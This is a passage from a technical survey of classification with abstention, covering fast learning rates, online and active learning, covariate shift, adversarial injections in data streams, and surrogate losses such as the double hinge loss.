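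Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy put the same argument in terms of convexity. Let the labels be 0 and 1 and an abstention be 1/2, and let the loss be the distance from the true label raised to a power q. A right answer then has loss 0, a wrong one has loss 1, and an abstention has loss (1/2)^q, which equals the penalty c when q = log₂(1/c). A penalty of 0.5 gives q = 1, where the loss is a straight line and its value at 1/2 is the average of its values at the two ends. A penalty of 0.4 gives q of about 1.32, and the loss at 1/2 is below that line by p = 0.1. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some fixed positive amount everywhere, and statisticians already knew that averaging near-best predictors gives fast rates under such losses. The best-known case is squared error, where q = 2 and c = 0.25.

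### The rates in numbers

The table compares the two bounds for v = 10, with constants and the δ term dropped.

| Examples n | Slow rate √(v/n) | Fast rate, c = 0.4 | Fast rate, c = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.069 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.0092 | 0.092 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032 | 0.0012 | 0.012 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.00032 | 0.000016 | 0.00016 |

The fast bound drops below the slow one at about 81,000 examples when c = 0.4, and at about 21 million when c = 0.49. A learner with fewer examples loses little by using the algorithm anyway. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove that replacing each abstention with a coin toss still gives the slow rate, up to a logarithmic factor.

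Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy simplified the algorithm so that it uses all the examples in both stages, and they give explicit constants. These are so large that, with v = 10, c = 0.4 and δ = 0.05, their bound starts to fall like 1/n only at about 125 million examples, where it guarantees an excess of 0.025. Proofs of this kind usually give loose bounds, so the algorithm may do much better, but the bound alone gives no reason to expect a gain on a dataset of ordinary size.

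Abstaining can also be a step towards a classifier that always answers. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy use a third batch of examples to give each disputed input its majority label. This keeps the fast rate if every r(x) is at most (1 − h)/2 and no two classifiers in the class disagree on more than some fixed number of inputs. Two cut-offs on a line can disagree on infinitely many inputs, and for such classes the rate is slow under some distributions.

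### Compared with whom?

A learner can easily beat f* when the penalty c for abstaining is small. In the earlier example with risks spread evenly from 0 to 1/2, the best classifier that always answers gets 25 per cent wrong. With a penalty of 0.1, a learner that ignores its examples and abstains on everything loses 0.1, so it beats f* by 0.15. The theorem is most informative when the error rate of f* is below c. It then also limits the share of abstentions to the error rate of f* divided by c, plus a little for the excess, much as Hellman and Raviv's inequality does.

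Competing with the best rule that may abstain is harder. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) notes that this takes on the order of 1/ε² examples, just as ordinary learning does. Suppose the penalty c is 0.4 and a common input has a risk of either 0.39 or 0.41. Chow's rule answers at 0.39 and abstains at 0.41, and the learner needs thousands of labels to tell which risk the input has. The difficult inputs are now those with a risk near c instead of 1/2.

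Herbei and Wegkamp made this harder comparison in *Classification with Reject Option* (2006) and got fast rates by assuming that few inputs have risks near c. One of their methods estimates the probability of the positive class and applies Chow's rule to the estimate. If every estimate is within t of the true probability, and the share of inputs whose true probability is within t of c or 1 − c is at most of order t^a, the excess loss is at most of order t^(1+a). In the example with evenly spread risks, a is 1. With c = 0.2 and estimates accurate to 0.02, the learner can choose wrongly only on the 8 per cent of inputs whose probability is within 0.02 of 0.2 or 0.8. Each wrong choice adds at most 0.02 to the expected loss, so the excess is at most 0.0016.

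Their other method is to choose, from a class of classifiers that may abstain, the one with the lowest penalised loss on the examples. Its rate also depends on how many inputs lie near the cut-offs. At c = 1/2, the bounds become those Tsybakov proved in 2004 for classifiers that always answer.

El-Yaniv and Wiener call these bounds "meaningless" for clean labels because they don't guarantee that abstaining helps at all, but add that this criticism may be unfair, since noisy labels are a much harder problem. With clean labels, every r(x) is zero under the Bayes classifier, so Chow's rule never abstains and the comparison reduces to ordinary excess risk. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's bound doesn't show a gain for clean labels either, because empirical risk minimisation already reaches order v/n there, up to a logarithm.

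Wiener and El-Yaniv's *Agnostic Selective Classification* sets a stricter goal for noisy labels. Wherever the learner answers, it must do as well as the best classifier in the class. The share of inputs on which it abstains shrinks to zero as examples accumulate, at a rate that depends on how far near-best classifiers can differ from the best one. In the example with one input, such a learner has to abstain until it has enough labels to tell 0.51 from 0.49. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's learner can sometimes disagree with f* and be wrong, so it doesn't need a limit on how far near-best classifiers differ from the best one.

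### Predicting against an adversary

Neu and Zhivotovskiy (2020), in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention*, find the same speed-up when the learner predicts labels one at a time and the sequence is not random. In each of T rounds, N experts each predict a label. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the true label in either case. An adversary chooses the labels, knowing the learner's strategy but not the outcomes of its random choices. The regret is the learner's expected total loss minus that of the best single expert.

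Without abstentions, the best possible guarantee is of order √(T ln N). With a fixed price c below 1/2, Neu and Zhivotovskiy's regret is at most

ln N / (2(1 − 2c)),

which doesn't depend on T. For 100 experts and c = 0.4 this is 11.5. The corresponding bound without abstentions is 152 after 10,000 rounds and 1,517 after a million. At c = 0.49 the regret with abstentions is at most 115.

The algorithm gives each expert a weight and multiplies it by e^(−2(1−2c)), which is 0.67 at c = 0.4, each time the expert makes a mistake. It abstains with probability equal to twice the minority's share of the weight, and otherwise answers with the majority. For example, if experts with 70 per cent of the weight predict "positive", it abstains with probability 0.6 and answers "positive" with probability 0.4. At c = 0.4, its expected loss is 0.24 if the label is positive and 0.64 if it is negative. Following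 an expert drawn at random by weight would give an expected loss of 0.30 or 0.70. The algorithm therefore saves 0.06 in either case, which is the minority's share times 1 − 2c. Over many rounds, these savings offset the extra loss from having to find the best expert.

The coin tosses are necessary here, unlike in learning from random examples. If the learner doesn't use them, the adversary can make every answer wrong and use the rounds with abstentions to help the better of two opposite experts, so the regret is at least cT/2.

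For penalties between 1/4 and 1/2, Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that no algorithm can improve on their rate by more than a constant factor. The same upper bound holds with more than two labels. If the penalty changes over time, rounds with a penalty near 1/2 add to the regret. For example, with 100 experts and the weights set for c = 0.4, 100 rounds with a penalty just under 1/2 raise the bound from 11.5 to 16.5, regardless of how many other rounds have a penalty of 0.4 or less.

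The feedback the learner gets after abstaining may also matter. Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2018) studied a version in which the experts can also abstain and the learner never sees the label when it abstains. Their guarantee is still of order √(T ln N), and Neu and Zhivotovskiy leave open whether a better one exists.

### Choosing which labels to buy

Labels often cost far more than inputs. In active learning, the learner chooses which inputs to have labelled from a large unlabelled pool. With clean labels, it can find a cut-off on a line by binary search, which takes of order ln(1/ε) labels rather than 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε. With noisy labels this advantage can disappear, as in the example with one input, where the learner has no choice of what to label and still needs of order 1/ε² labels.

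Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy recover the advantage by letting the learner abstain at a price of 1/2 − p. For a fixed δ, the number of labels is of order

(θv/p²) × ln²(v/(pε)),

and the penalised loss then exceeds the error rate of f* by at most ε. Here θ is the disagreement coefficient. Take any classifier and all others that differ from it on at most a share s of inputs, for s no smaller than ε/p. The inputs on which any two of these disagree make up at most a share θs. For cut-offs θ is 2, because each cut-off can move by s in either direction. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 then roughly doubles the number of labels, whereas 1/ε² grows a hundredfold. For other classes θ can grow as ε shrinks, but the total never exceeds order (1/ε) ln²(1/ε) for fixed v and p. The factor 1/p² is 100 at a price of 0.4 and 10,000 at 0.49, so the savings appear only when ε is well below p.

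The algorithm works in rounds that double in size. In each round it buys labels only for the inputs on which the surviving classifiers disagree, and drops the classifiers that do clearly worse than the best survivor. It then checks how much the survivors still disagree:

- If two of them disagree on a large share of inputs, it stops and builds a classifier that abstains on disputed inputs, as in Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's method. The saving pD is then so large that this classifier beats f* outright.
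- If they disagree on only a small share, the next round needs few labels, and the algorithm continues.

When the Bayes classifier is in the class, every r(x) is at most (1 − h)/2, and p is at most h/4, the algorithm abstains on at most a fraction 4ε/h of inputs.

This algorithm and Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy's both have to find the classifier with the fewest errors, which can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* gives the first computationally efficient algorithm with a comparable reduction in the number of labels needed. It learns functions that estimate the probability of the positive class, and assumes that the true probability function is among them. For each input, the functions that still fit the data give a range of plausible probabilities. If that whole range lies within p of 1/2, the learner abstains and requests no label. It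 requests one only if the range includes 1/2 and extends beyond that band. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) presents the same approach and stresses that it builds the abstaining classifier from these ranges, so the classifier need not belong to the original class.

Many active learners request labels where they are most uncertain, so they keep getting labels that are close to a coin toss. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* constructs a problem in which every learner of this kind has an excess risk of at least order 1/B after B labels. The paper's new algorithm refuses to request such labels, and on this problem it reaches any excess risk ε with a number of labels that grows only as a power of ln(1/ε).

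### Limits on the errors in each class

The fast rates depend on the fixed penalty for abstaining and on comparing the learner with a classifier that always answers. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) replaces the penalty with a separate limit on the error rate among inputs of each of the two classes, and minimises the share of abstentions. The learner picks one region of inputs for each class and abstains where the regions overlap. It is compared with the best pair of regions that the hypothesis class allows, which may also overlap and so lead to abstentions. The learner's excess share of abstentions is of order √(v/n) up to logarithms, and the paper proves that no learner can do better in general.

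The lower bound uses pairs of inputs in which one input is slightly more common in class 0 and the other in class 1. A learner that knew which was which could meet both limits without abstaining. But the differences are of order √(v/n), which is too small to identify reliably from n examples. Each mistake forces the learner to let the regions overlap in order to stay within its limits. Letting the learner exceed the limits by a small amount of the same order doesn't change the rate.

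Kalan and colleagues also show why a learner needs either some slack in the limits or some randomness. They construct a case in which any deterministic classifier with both error rates strictly below their limits must abstain on every input, although one that exactly meets the limits never abstains. Their randomised learner avoids exceeding the limits by sometimes replacing a region with the set of all inputs. If the limit for a class is 5 per cent and the learnt region might miss 5.5 per cent, it does this about 9 per cent of the time, which brings the average back to about 5 per cent but increases abstentions.

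## What can be guaranteed when the test data differ from the training data?

Except in the online game against an adversary, the learning guarantees so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, which is often false. A system trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no examples of COVID-19, and spammers distort images in ways that are missing from a filter's training data. Covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for each input stays the same.

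### Inputs of a kind never seen

Suppose there are two kinds of input, each with one fixed label. Every training example is of the first kind, but half of the test inputs are of the second. The training data carry no information about the second kind's label, so a learner that always answers may get all of those inputs wrong, however many training examples it has. Guessing at random still gets half of them wrong on average. A learner that abstains on the second kind incurs a penalty of c on each of those inputs, or c/2 averaged over all test inputs. At c = 0.1 the loss is 0.05, whatever the second kind's label is.

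Abstaining isn't enough to guarantee a low error rate if the selector looks at one input at a time. Anyone who finds a single input that the classifier confidently gets wrong can send it a thousand times, and the classifier will get it wrong each time. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) therefore give the learner the unlabelled test inputs as a batch, where a thousand near-copies of an input that was rare in training stand out.

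### Minimising the worst case

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use such a batch to minimise the penalised loss. ("OOD" means out of distribution.) The learner has n training examples with clean labels and n unlabelled test inputs x₁, …, xₙ. It picks a classifier h that makes no errors on the training examples, then chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining on each test input. If the true classifier were g, the average loss would be

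ℓ(g, a) = (1/n) Σ [c aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ) × 1{g(xᵢ) ≠ h(xᵢ)}],

where the last factor is 1 if g and h disagree on xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know the true classifier, but it knows that this classifier is in the version space V, the set of classifiers that fit every training example. So it solves

min over a of max over g in V of ℓ(g, a).

The learner knows c, h, V and the test inputs, which are all this problem depends on. The true classifier is one of the g's, so the learner's actual loss is at most the maximum over g. No other choice of a has a smaller maximum, even one made with knowledge of both distributions.

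Suppose each classifier labels an interval on a line positive and everything outside it negative, all the training examples are negative, and h always answers "negative". The training points divide the line into gaps, and the true interval could fill any one of them. Of 1,000 test inputs, 100 fall in one gap and the other 900 fall in 300 gaps, three to each. At c = 0.1, answering every input has a worst-case loss of 100, because all 100 inputs in the crowded gap could be positive. Abstaining wherever the classifiers consistent with the training data disagree means abstaining on every input, which also gives a loss of 100. The min-max solution abstains on 97 of the 100 inputs in the crowded gap, or on each with probability 0.97, and answers the rest. Its worst-case loss is 9.7 for abstentions plus 3 for errors, which is 12.7 in total, or 0.0127 per input. Answering three inputs in the crowded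 gap doesn't increase the worst case, because each of the other gaps already has three possible errors.

### Finding the worst classifier

The hard step is computing the maximum over V, which may be infinite. Kalai and Kanade reduce it to ordinary error minimisation on an artificial dataset. This dataset contains 4n² copies of each training example and about 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies of each test input, with the test copies labelled the opposite of h's answer. There are at most 3n² test copies altogether, so a classifier that minimises errors on this dataset must classify every training example correctly. It therefore stays in V and, subject to that, disagrees with h on as many answered test inputs as possible.

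The learner then raises the abstention probability where this classifier disagrees with h, lowers it where they agree, and looks for a new worst classifier. For each fixed g the loss is linear in a, so the maximum over g is convex in a, and a standard method gets within 1/n of the best value in a polynomial number of steps. But each step requires exact error minimisation, which is NP-hard for many simple classes.

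### The bound

The total variation distance between the training distribution P and the test distribution Q is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all inputs. It is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they don't overlap. For any P and Q, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected penalised loss is at most

c × TV(P, Q) + 2v log₂(3n)/n,

where v is the VC dimension. If 10 per cent of test inputs are of an unseen kind and the rest follow the training distribution, the distance is 0.1. With c = 0.1, v = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 0.01 + 0.03 = 0.04. Most of it is the ordinary cost of learning from 10,000 examples, which would remain if nothing had shifted. Below about 2,900 examples the bound is over 0.1, which the learner could get by abstaining on everything.

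The proof uses a hypothetical abstention rule that requires knowing P and Q. Wherever Q(x) is larger than P(x), the rule abstains on x with probability 1 − P(x)/Q(x). It abstains on an average share TV(P, Q) of the inputs, and the inputs it answers look like part of a sample from P. Two classifiers in V are unlikely to disagree on many inputs in a sample from P. If they disagree on k of the 2n pooled training and fresh inputs, but on none of the training inputs, all k must be in the fresh half. This has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. The class can label the pool in at most about (2n)ᵛ ways, so k is unlikely to be much larger than 2v log₂(2n).

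Total variation can overstate the difficulty. If P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q is uniform on its lower half, the distance is 0.5 even though P already covers the whole range of Q. A refined version of the theorem multiplies c only by the excess of Q over k times P, and multiplies the learning term by k. In this example Q never exceeds 2P, so setting k = 2 removes the c term, and with the same c, v and n the bound falls from 0.08 to 0.06.

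These bounds hold on average over samples. A guarantee for nearly every sample must allow an extra loss of order c/√n, because the number of unseen inputs in the batch varies by chance. Kalai and Kanade also extend the method to linear regression, where the learning term is of order log n/√n and the algorithm is efficient without assuming access to an error minimiser.

### Corrupted test inputs

In another version, the test inputs start out as a sample from P and an adversary replaces as many as it likes with anything at all. The adversary may know the training data, h and the algorithm, but the true classifier still sets the labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, the loss is at most

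c × (share of inputs replaced) + (2v log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n.

If the adversary replaces 5 per cent of the inputs, then with δ = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, the bound is 0.005 + 0.029 = 0.034. The learner can't tell which inputs were replaced, but it gets the same bound as if it could and abstained on exactly those. The minimisation includes that choice, so the minimum can't be worse.

### Two limits in place of one price

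PQ learning, the 2020 model of Goldwasser and colleagues, separately limits the joint error on the test distribution Q and the share of abstentions on the training distribution P, with no penalty for abstaining. No fixed limit on test abstentions is possible, because the whole test set may be unfamiliar, but the share of abstentions under Q is at most the share under P plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

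Their algorithm, Rejectron, also starts from a classifier h that fits the training data. It looks for another classifier that fits the training data but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the test inputs Rejectron still answers. It abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats until no such classifier is left. Since the true classifier is among the candidates, it then disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the test inputs, counting only answered ones. With v = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the theorem limits errors to 17 per cent of a corrupted test set and abstentions to 17 per cent of the natural inputs. At c = 0.1 and 5 per cent corruption, the penalised loss can be up to 0.19, against 0.034 from the min-max bound.

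The gap reflects a difference in rates, √(v/n) versus v/n ignoring logarithms, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can avoid the slower one. To see why, suppose that 100 rare inputs each make up 1/10,000 of the training distribution P and 1/100 of the test distribution Q, and that exactly one of them is positive. After 10,000 examples, about 37 of the 100 haven't appeared. Abstaining on those 37 means abstaining on 0.37 per cent of P. Answering "negative" on them gives an expected error of 0.37 per cent on Q, because the positive one is among them with probability 0.37. If the learner abstains on some of the 37 and answers "negative" on the rest, the abstention rate on P and the expected error on Q still add up to 0.37 per cent, far above 1/n = 0.01 per cent.

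The penalised loss measures errors and abstentions on the same test inputs, and its bound already includes c times the distance between P and Q. Here that distance is 0.99, so at c = 0.1 this term is 0.099, well above a loss of 0.0037. The lower bound still holds, but it no longer matters. Kalai and Kanade also recover the PQ guarantee, at its slower rate, by running their method with an abstention penalty near √(v/n) on a batch made mostly of training-distribution inputs, but the PQ guarantee does not imply theirs.

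### Computing time

An efficient learner that met the min-max bound at every abstention penalty would also be an efficient PQ learner, and PQ learning is hard for some simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) showed that PQ learning is exactly as hard as reliable learning, which means finding a classifier with almost no false positives and as few false negatives as possible when labels may be arbitrarily noisy. Efficient reliable learning is possible for parities but probably not for conjunctions, since an efficient method for conjunctions would also learn DNF formulas ("this and that, or those two, or …"), a long-standing open problem.

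Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that refusing a whole test set is no easier than abstaining on single inputs. A learner that refuses a test set has detected some difference between the training and test samples, which gives it a weak clue about individual inputs. Their reduction strengthens this clue by dividing the inputs into regions until the learner can abstain on those that contain almost only test data. Linear classifiers are therefore hard to learn in both models, but they become easy if the learner may ask for the labels of inputs of its choice before it sees the test set.

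Assumptions about the training inputs also help, even if the test inputs remain arbitrary. For normally distributed training inputs, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms for linear classifiers that run in time polynomial in the number of dimensions at a fixed accuracy. For DNF formulas of size s on d uniformly random bits, *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) cut the exponent of d in the running time from about √s to order (log s)².

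### Injected inputs in a stream

Many systems must answer each input as it arrives, without seeing a whole batch first. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) studies a stream of T inputs drawn from a clean distribution, into which an adversary may inject any number of others, all correctly labelled. The learner is penalized for every mistake, but for abstentions only on clean inputs, and it never finds out which inputs were clean. The paper avoids a fixed penalty c for every abstention because, under such a penalty, an adversary who injected half the stream could force a loss proportional to T.

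The table gives upper bounds on mistakes plus clean abstentions, without constants and logarithms other than log T in the first two rows.

| Clean distribution | Class | Injections | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Any with VC dimension v | May react to the learner | v² log T | Goel and colleagues |
| Known | Any with VC dimension v | May react to the learner | v log T | Blanchard and colleagues |
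| Unknown | VC dimension 1 | May react to the learner | √T | Goel and colleagues |
| Unknown | Lines in a plane | May react to the learner | T^(2/3) | Edelman and Goel |
| Unknown | Any with VC dimension v | Fixed in advance | v² T^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| Unknown | Any with VC dimension v | Fixed in advance | √(vT) | Blanchard and colleagues |

The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that for some class of VC dimension 1, every learner's total penalty is at least of order √T. The proof divides the stream into √T blocks, each with its own distribution, and makes one block, chosen at random, the clean one. An abstention is therefore penalized with probability 1/√T. Within a block, about one input in √T is positive, and the learner can't tell which from earlier rounds,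 so an answer is wrong with probability of order 1/√T. Whether the learner answers or abstains, its expected penalty over T rounds is about √T.

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, then showed that when the injections are fixed in advance, the best possible tradeoff is order T^α mistakes against order vT^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. Their algorithm keeps a score of how much the surviving classifiers can still disagree. It abstains if the score would stay high under either label, and otherwise predicts the label that leaves the score higher, so each mistake cuts the score by a fixed factor. With a known distribution, v = 10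 and a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and an expected two clean abstentions. When the distribution is unknown and the adversary reacts, linear classifiers are learnable, but Yu and Blanchard leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is.

### Noisy labels and unknown classes

The min-max method for classification needs clean labels, because with noisy labels there may be no classifier that fits all the training data, which leaves V empty. In the PQ model, Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best classifier errs on a share η of both distributions, no learner can guarantee less than order √η errors and abstentions, so 1 per cent noise can mean something like 10 per cent errors and abstentions. The method of Chandrasekaran and colleagues tolerates noise, but its error bound depends on the training error divided by the permitted rate of abstentions. If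 one classifier is the best on both distributions, wrong on 1 per cent of training inputs and on no test inputs, and the learner may abstain on 10 per cent of P, the bound allows a joint error of about 20 per cent on the test set.

For the injection model, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) handles randomly flipped labels, but only for thresholds on an interval and when the clean distribution is known. Casacuberta and Kanade combine a fixed penalty for abstaining with arbitrary noise in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention*. They train one predictor and adapt it afterwards to any penalty, but assume that the test data come from the training distribution.

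The learner must also know a small class of functions that contains the true one. With n = 10,000, c = 0.1 and 10 per cent unseen inputs, the min-max bound is no better than abstaining on everything once v exceeds about 30, so it is no help for neural networks of any useful size.

In modest experiments, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters. They ran one test on many copies of letters it had misread and another on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that uses no labels to decide where to abstain kept accuracy high, abstaining mostly on the repeated errors or the capitals. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method to classify gender from photographs of faces, and recommend collecting more diverse training data, even at greater expense. Commercial systems have been very inaccurate on dark-skinned faces,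 probably because they were trained on light-skinned ones, and a selective classifier might simply abstain more often on dark-skinned people.

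## How can a model be trained on a loss that counts errors and abstentions?

The algorithms in the last three sections mostly search a class for the classifier with the fewest errors, a search that can take impractically long. People train neural networks by gradient descent instead. At each step they compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

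Gradient descent doesn't work on the penalised loss. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 training examples, 40 of them wrongly, and abstains on the other 100. With an abstention penalty of c = 0.1, its loss is 0.05. A tiny change in one parameter shifts the model's scores a little but almost never changes a decision, so the loss stays at 0.05 and the gradient is zero. At the points where a decision does change, the loss jumps and has no gradient. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss instead, which is a function of the scores with a useful slope.

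### What a surrogate has to preserve

A surrogate is consistent if, for every distribution, any sequence of models whose surrogate loss approaches its minimum also has a penalised loss that approaches its minimum. Both minima are over all possible functions. Theorists usually check this one input at a time, by fixing the class probabilities, finding the scores with the lowest expected surrogate loss, and seeing whether those scores lead to the same decision as Chow's rule. This property is called calibration, and *Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the pointwise version of consistency.

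Real models come from a restricted class, such as linear functions or networks of a given size, and consistency guarantees nothing about the best member of such a class. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, adds that the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Mao's thesis instead proves bounds for a fixed class, of the form

penalised excess + gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess + gap),

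where each excess is measured from the best member of the class and Γ is an increasing function. Each gap is the difference between the lowest average loss that any one member reaches and the average of the lowest losses that members reach at each input separately. Suppose half of the inputs are certainly positive, half are certainly negative, and the class contains only "always positive" and "always negative". Either classifier gets half of the inputs wrong, but for each input one of the two is right, so the gap for the error rate is 0.5. If the class contains all functions, the gaps are zero for the losses in this section.

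A weaker property, realizable consistency, applies only to problems where some member of the class has zero penalised loss. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if, on every such problem, minimising it within the class also brings the penalised loss to zero.

### Estimating probabilities first

The oldest method leaves c out of training altogether. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a score s(x), the logistic loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)). If the positive class has probability p, the expected loss is lowest at s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so the score reveals the probability. Chow's rule then becomes a threshold, and the classifier abstains when

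|s(x)| ≤ ln(1/c − 1).

At c = 0.2 this threshold is 1.39. With k classes, people train the model on cross-entropy, which is minus the log of the probability it gives the true label, and have it answer when its largest probability is above 1 − c. If the penalty changes later, only the threshold has to change. Yuan and Wegkamp (2010) studied the consistency of such methods.

Thresholding the score to decide when to abstain does not work with every loss. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ys), which support vector machines use, has its lowest expected value at a score of +1 for every p above 0.5. The ideal score is therefore the same at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.99, so no threshold can make the model abstain on the first input and predict on the second.

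### The double hinge loss

Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, repair the hinge loss by adding a second bend. With z = ys, their loss is

- 1 − ((1 − c)/c) z if z is below 0,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
- 0 if z is above 1.

The abstention penalty c sets the slope of the loss where the score has the wrong sign. At c = 0.5 the slope is −1 and the loss is the ordinary hinge loss. At c = 0.2 the slope is −4, and at c = 0.05 it is −19.

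For a given input, the expected double hinge loss is piecewise linear in the score, with corners at −1, 0 and 1, so one of those three scores always minimises it. The expected losses there are p/c, 1 and (1 − p)/c. Multiplied by c, these are the expected penalised losses of answering "negative" (p), abstaining (c) and answering "positive" (1 − p). The table shows the expected value of this loss at c = 0.2.

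| Probability of positive | Score −1 | Score 0 | Score 1 | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 1 | **0.5** | Answer "positive" |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | **1** | 1.5 | Abstain |
| 0.1 | **0.5** | 1 | 4.5 | Answer "negative" |

A trained score rarely equals −1, 0 or 1 exactly, so the classifier abstains when the score is between −1/2 and 1/2. With that threshold, Bartlett and Wegkamp prove that the excess penalised loss is at most 2c times the excess double hinge loss. For example, at c = 0.2, a model within 0.05 of the lowest possible double hinge loss is within 0.02 of the lowest possible penalised loss. The double hinge loss is convex, so a standard solver can find the best kernel machine, a linear classifier in a transformed space.

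A model trained with the double hinge loss doesn't estimate probabilities, so it must be retrained whenever the penalty for abstaining changes. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) uses a version of this loss that trains the model to estimate probabilities only near c and 1 − c, the two values where Chow's rule changes its decision.

### Is a confidence threshold enough?

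All of these methods abstain when the classifier's own score is close to zero. Chow's rule justifies this if the score reflects the true probabilities, but critics argue it often doesn't.

Errors in a classifier's confidence estimates can make a single abstention threshold perform poorly. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.9 on two equally large groups of inputs. It answers "A" on the first group and is right 80 per cent of the time, and it answers "B" on the second and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the abstention penalty is c = 0.15, it should abstain on the first group and answer the second, for an average loss of 0.125. A single threshold treats the groups alike and gives a loss of 0.15 whether the classifier answers both or abstains on both. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports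 better results on remote-sensing images.

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, show that restricting the class of predictors can cause another kind of failure, even with unlimited data. In a numerical version of their example, x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Labels are coin tosses below 0.4, always negative from 0.4 to 0.6, and always positive above 0.6. The best linear predictor is h(x) = x − 0.6. At c = 0.2, the best policy uses this predictor and abstains below 0.4, for a loss of 0.08. But the predictor's score is closest to zero around 0.6, where its answers are always right, and far from zero at 0.1, where the labels are random. As a result, no threshold on |h(x)| gets the loss below 0.20, the same loss as answering everything or abstaining on everything. Moving the predictor's cut-off to 0.3 and abstaining within 0.3 of it lowers the loss to 0.12, but this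 policy also abstains on the easy inputs from 0.4 to 0.6.

The example is consistent with the result of Franc and colleagues that the best selector for a fixed classifier is a threshold on its conditional risk. Here the conditional risk is 0.5 for inputs below 0.4 and zero for inputs above it, so a threshold on the risk works perfectly. The score fails because it doesn't rank inputs by risk. The dispute is therefore about how well a model's score measures its risk, which depends on the model and the data.

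### A separate abstainer

Cortes and colleagues train two functions together. The predictor's score h(x) gives the label, and the abstainer's score a(x) decides whether to answer, which happens when a(x) is above zero. In the example, h(x) = x − 0.6 and a(x) = x − 0.4 are both linear and give the best policy. Their main surrogate, called Max Hinge, is

max(1 + (a − yh)/2, c (1 − a/(1 − 2c)), 0).

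The first term penalises answering wrongly and the second penalises abstaining. The price c multiplies the second term and also sets its slope.

Cortes and colleagues prove that the surrogate's minimiser over all functions makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. At c = 0.2, the ideal scores for a "positive" answer are h = 2.6 and a = 0.6, and the surrogate is 0 if the label is positive and 2.6 if it is negative. The ideal scores for abstaining are h = 0 and a = −0.96, and the surrogate is 0.52 for either label. These values are the penalised losses for a correct answer (0), an error (1) and an abstention (0.2), multiplied by 3 − 2c, which is 2.6 here.

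The excess penalised loss is at most 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)) times the excess surrogate loss. This factor rises from 2.1 at c = 0.2 to 18 at c = 0.45, so the bound weakens as c approaches one half. The bound applies only to minimising over all functions, so minimising Max Hinge over linear functions may not find the best linear pair. Max Hinge is, however, realizable-consistent if the predictor's class allows any positive rescaling of its scores. In several experiments with kernel machines, training the pair gave notably lower losses than the double hinge loss.

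### An extra class

With more than two classes, a simpler idea is to treat "abstain" as class k + 1. The model scores each of the k labels and abstaining, then chooses the option with the highest score. But no training example has the label "abstain".

The penalised loss itself suggests how to train the extra score. Count a mistake whenever the model's output differs from the true label, and count abstaining as a mistake too. For any output, the penalised loss then equals

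1{output is not y} + (1 − c) × 1{output is not "abstain"} − (1 − c),

where 1{·} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A right answer gives 0 + (1 − c) − (1 − c) = 0, a wrong one gives 1, and an abstention gives 1 − (1 − c) = c. The last term is a constant, so it doesn't affect training. Replacing each of the other two with an ordinary classification loss ℓ gives the surrogate

ℓ(y) + (1 − c) ℓ(k + 1).

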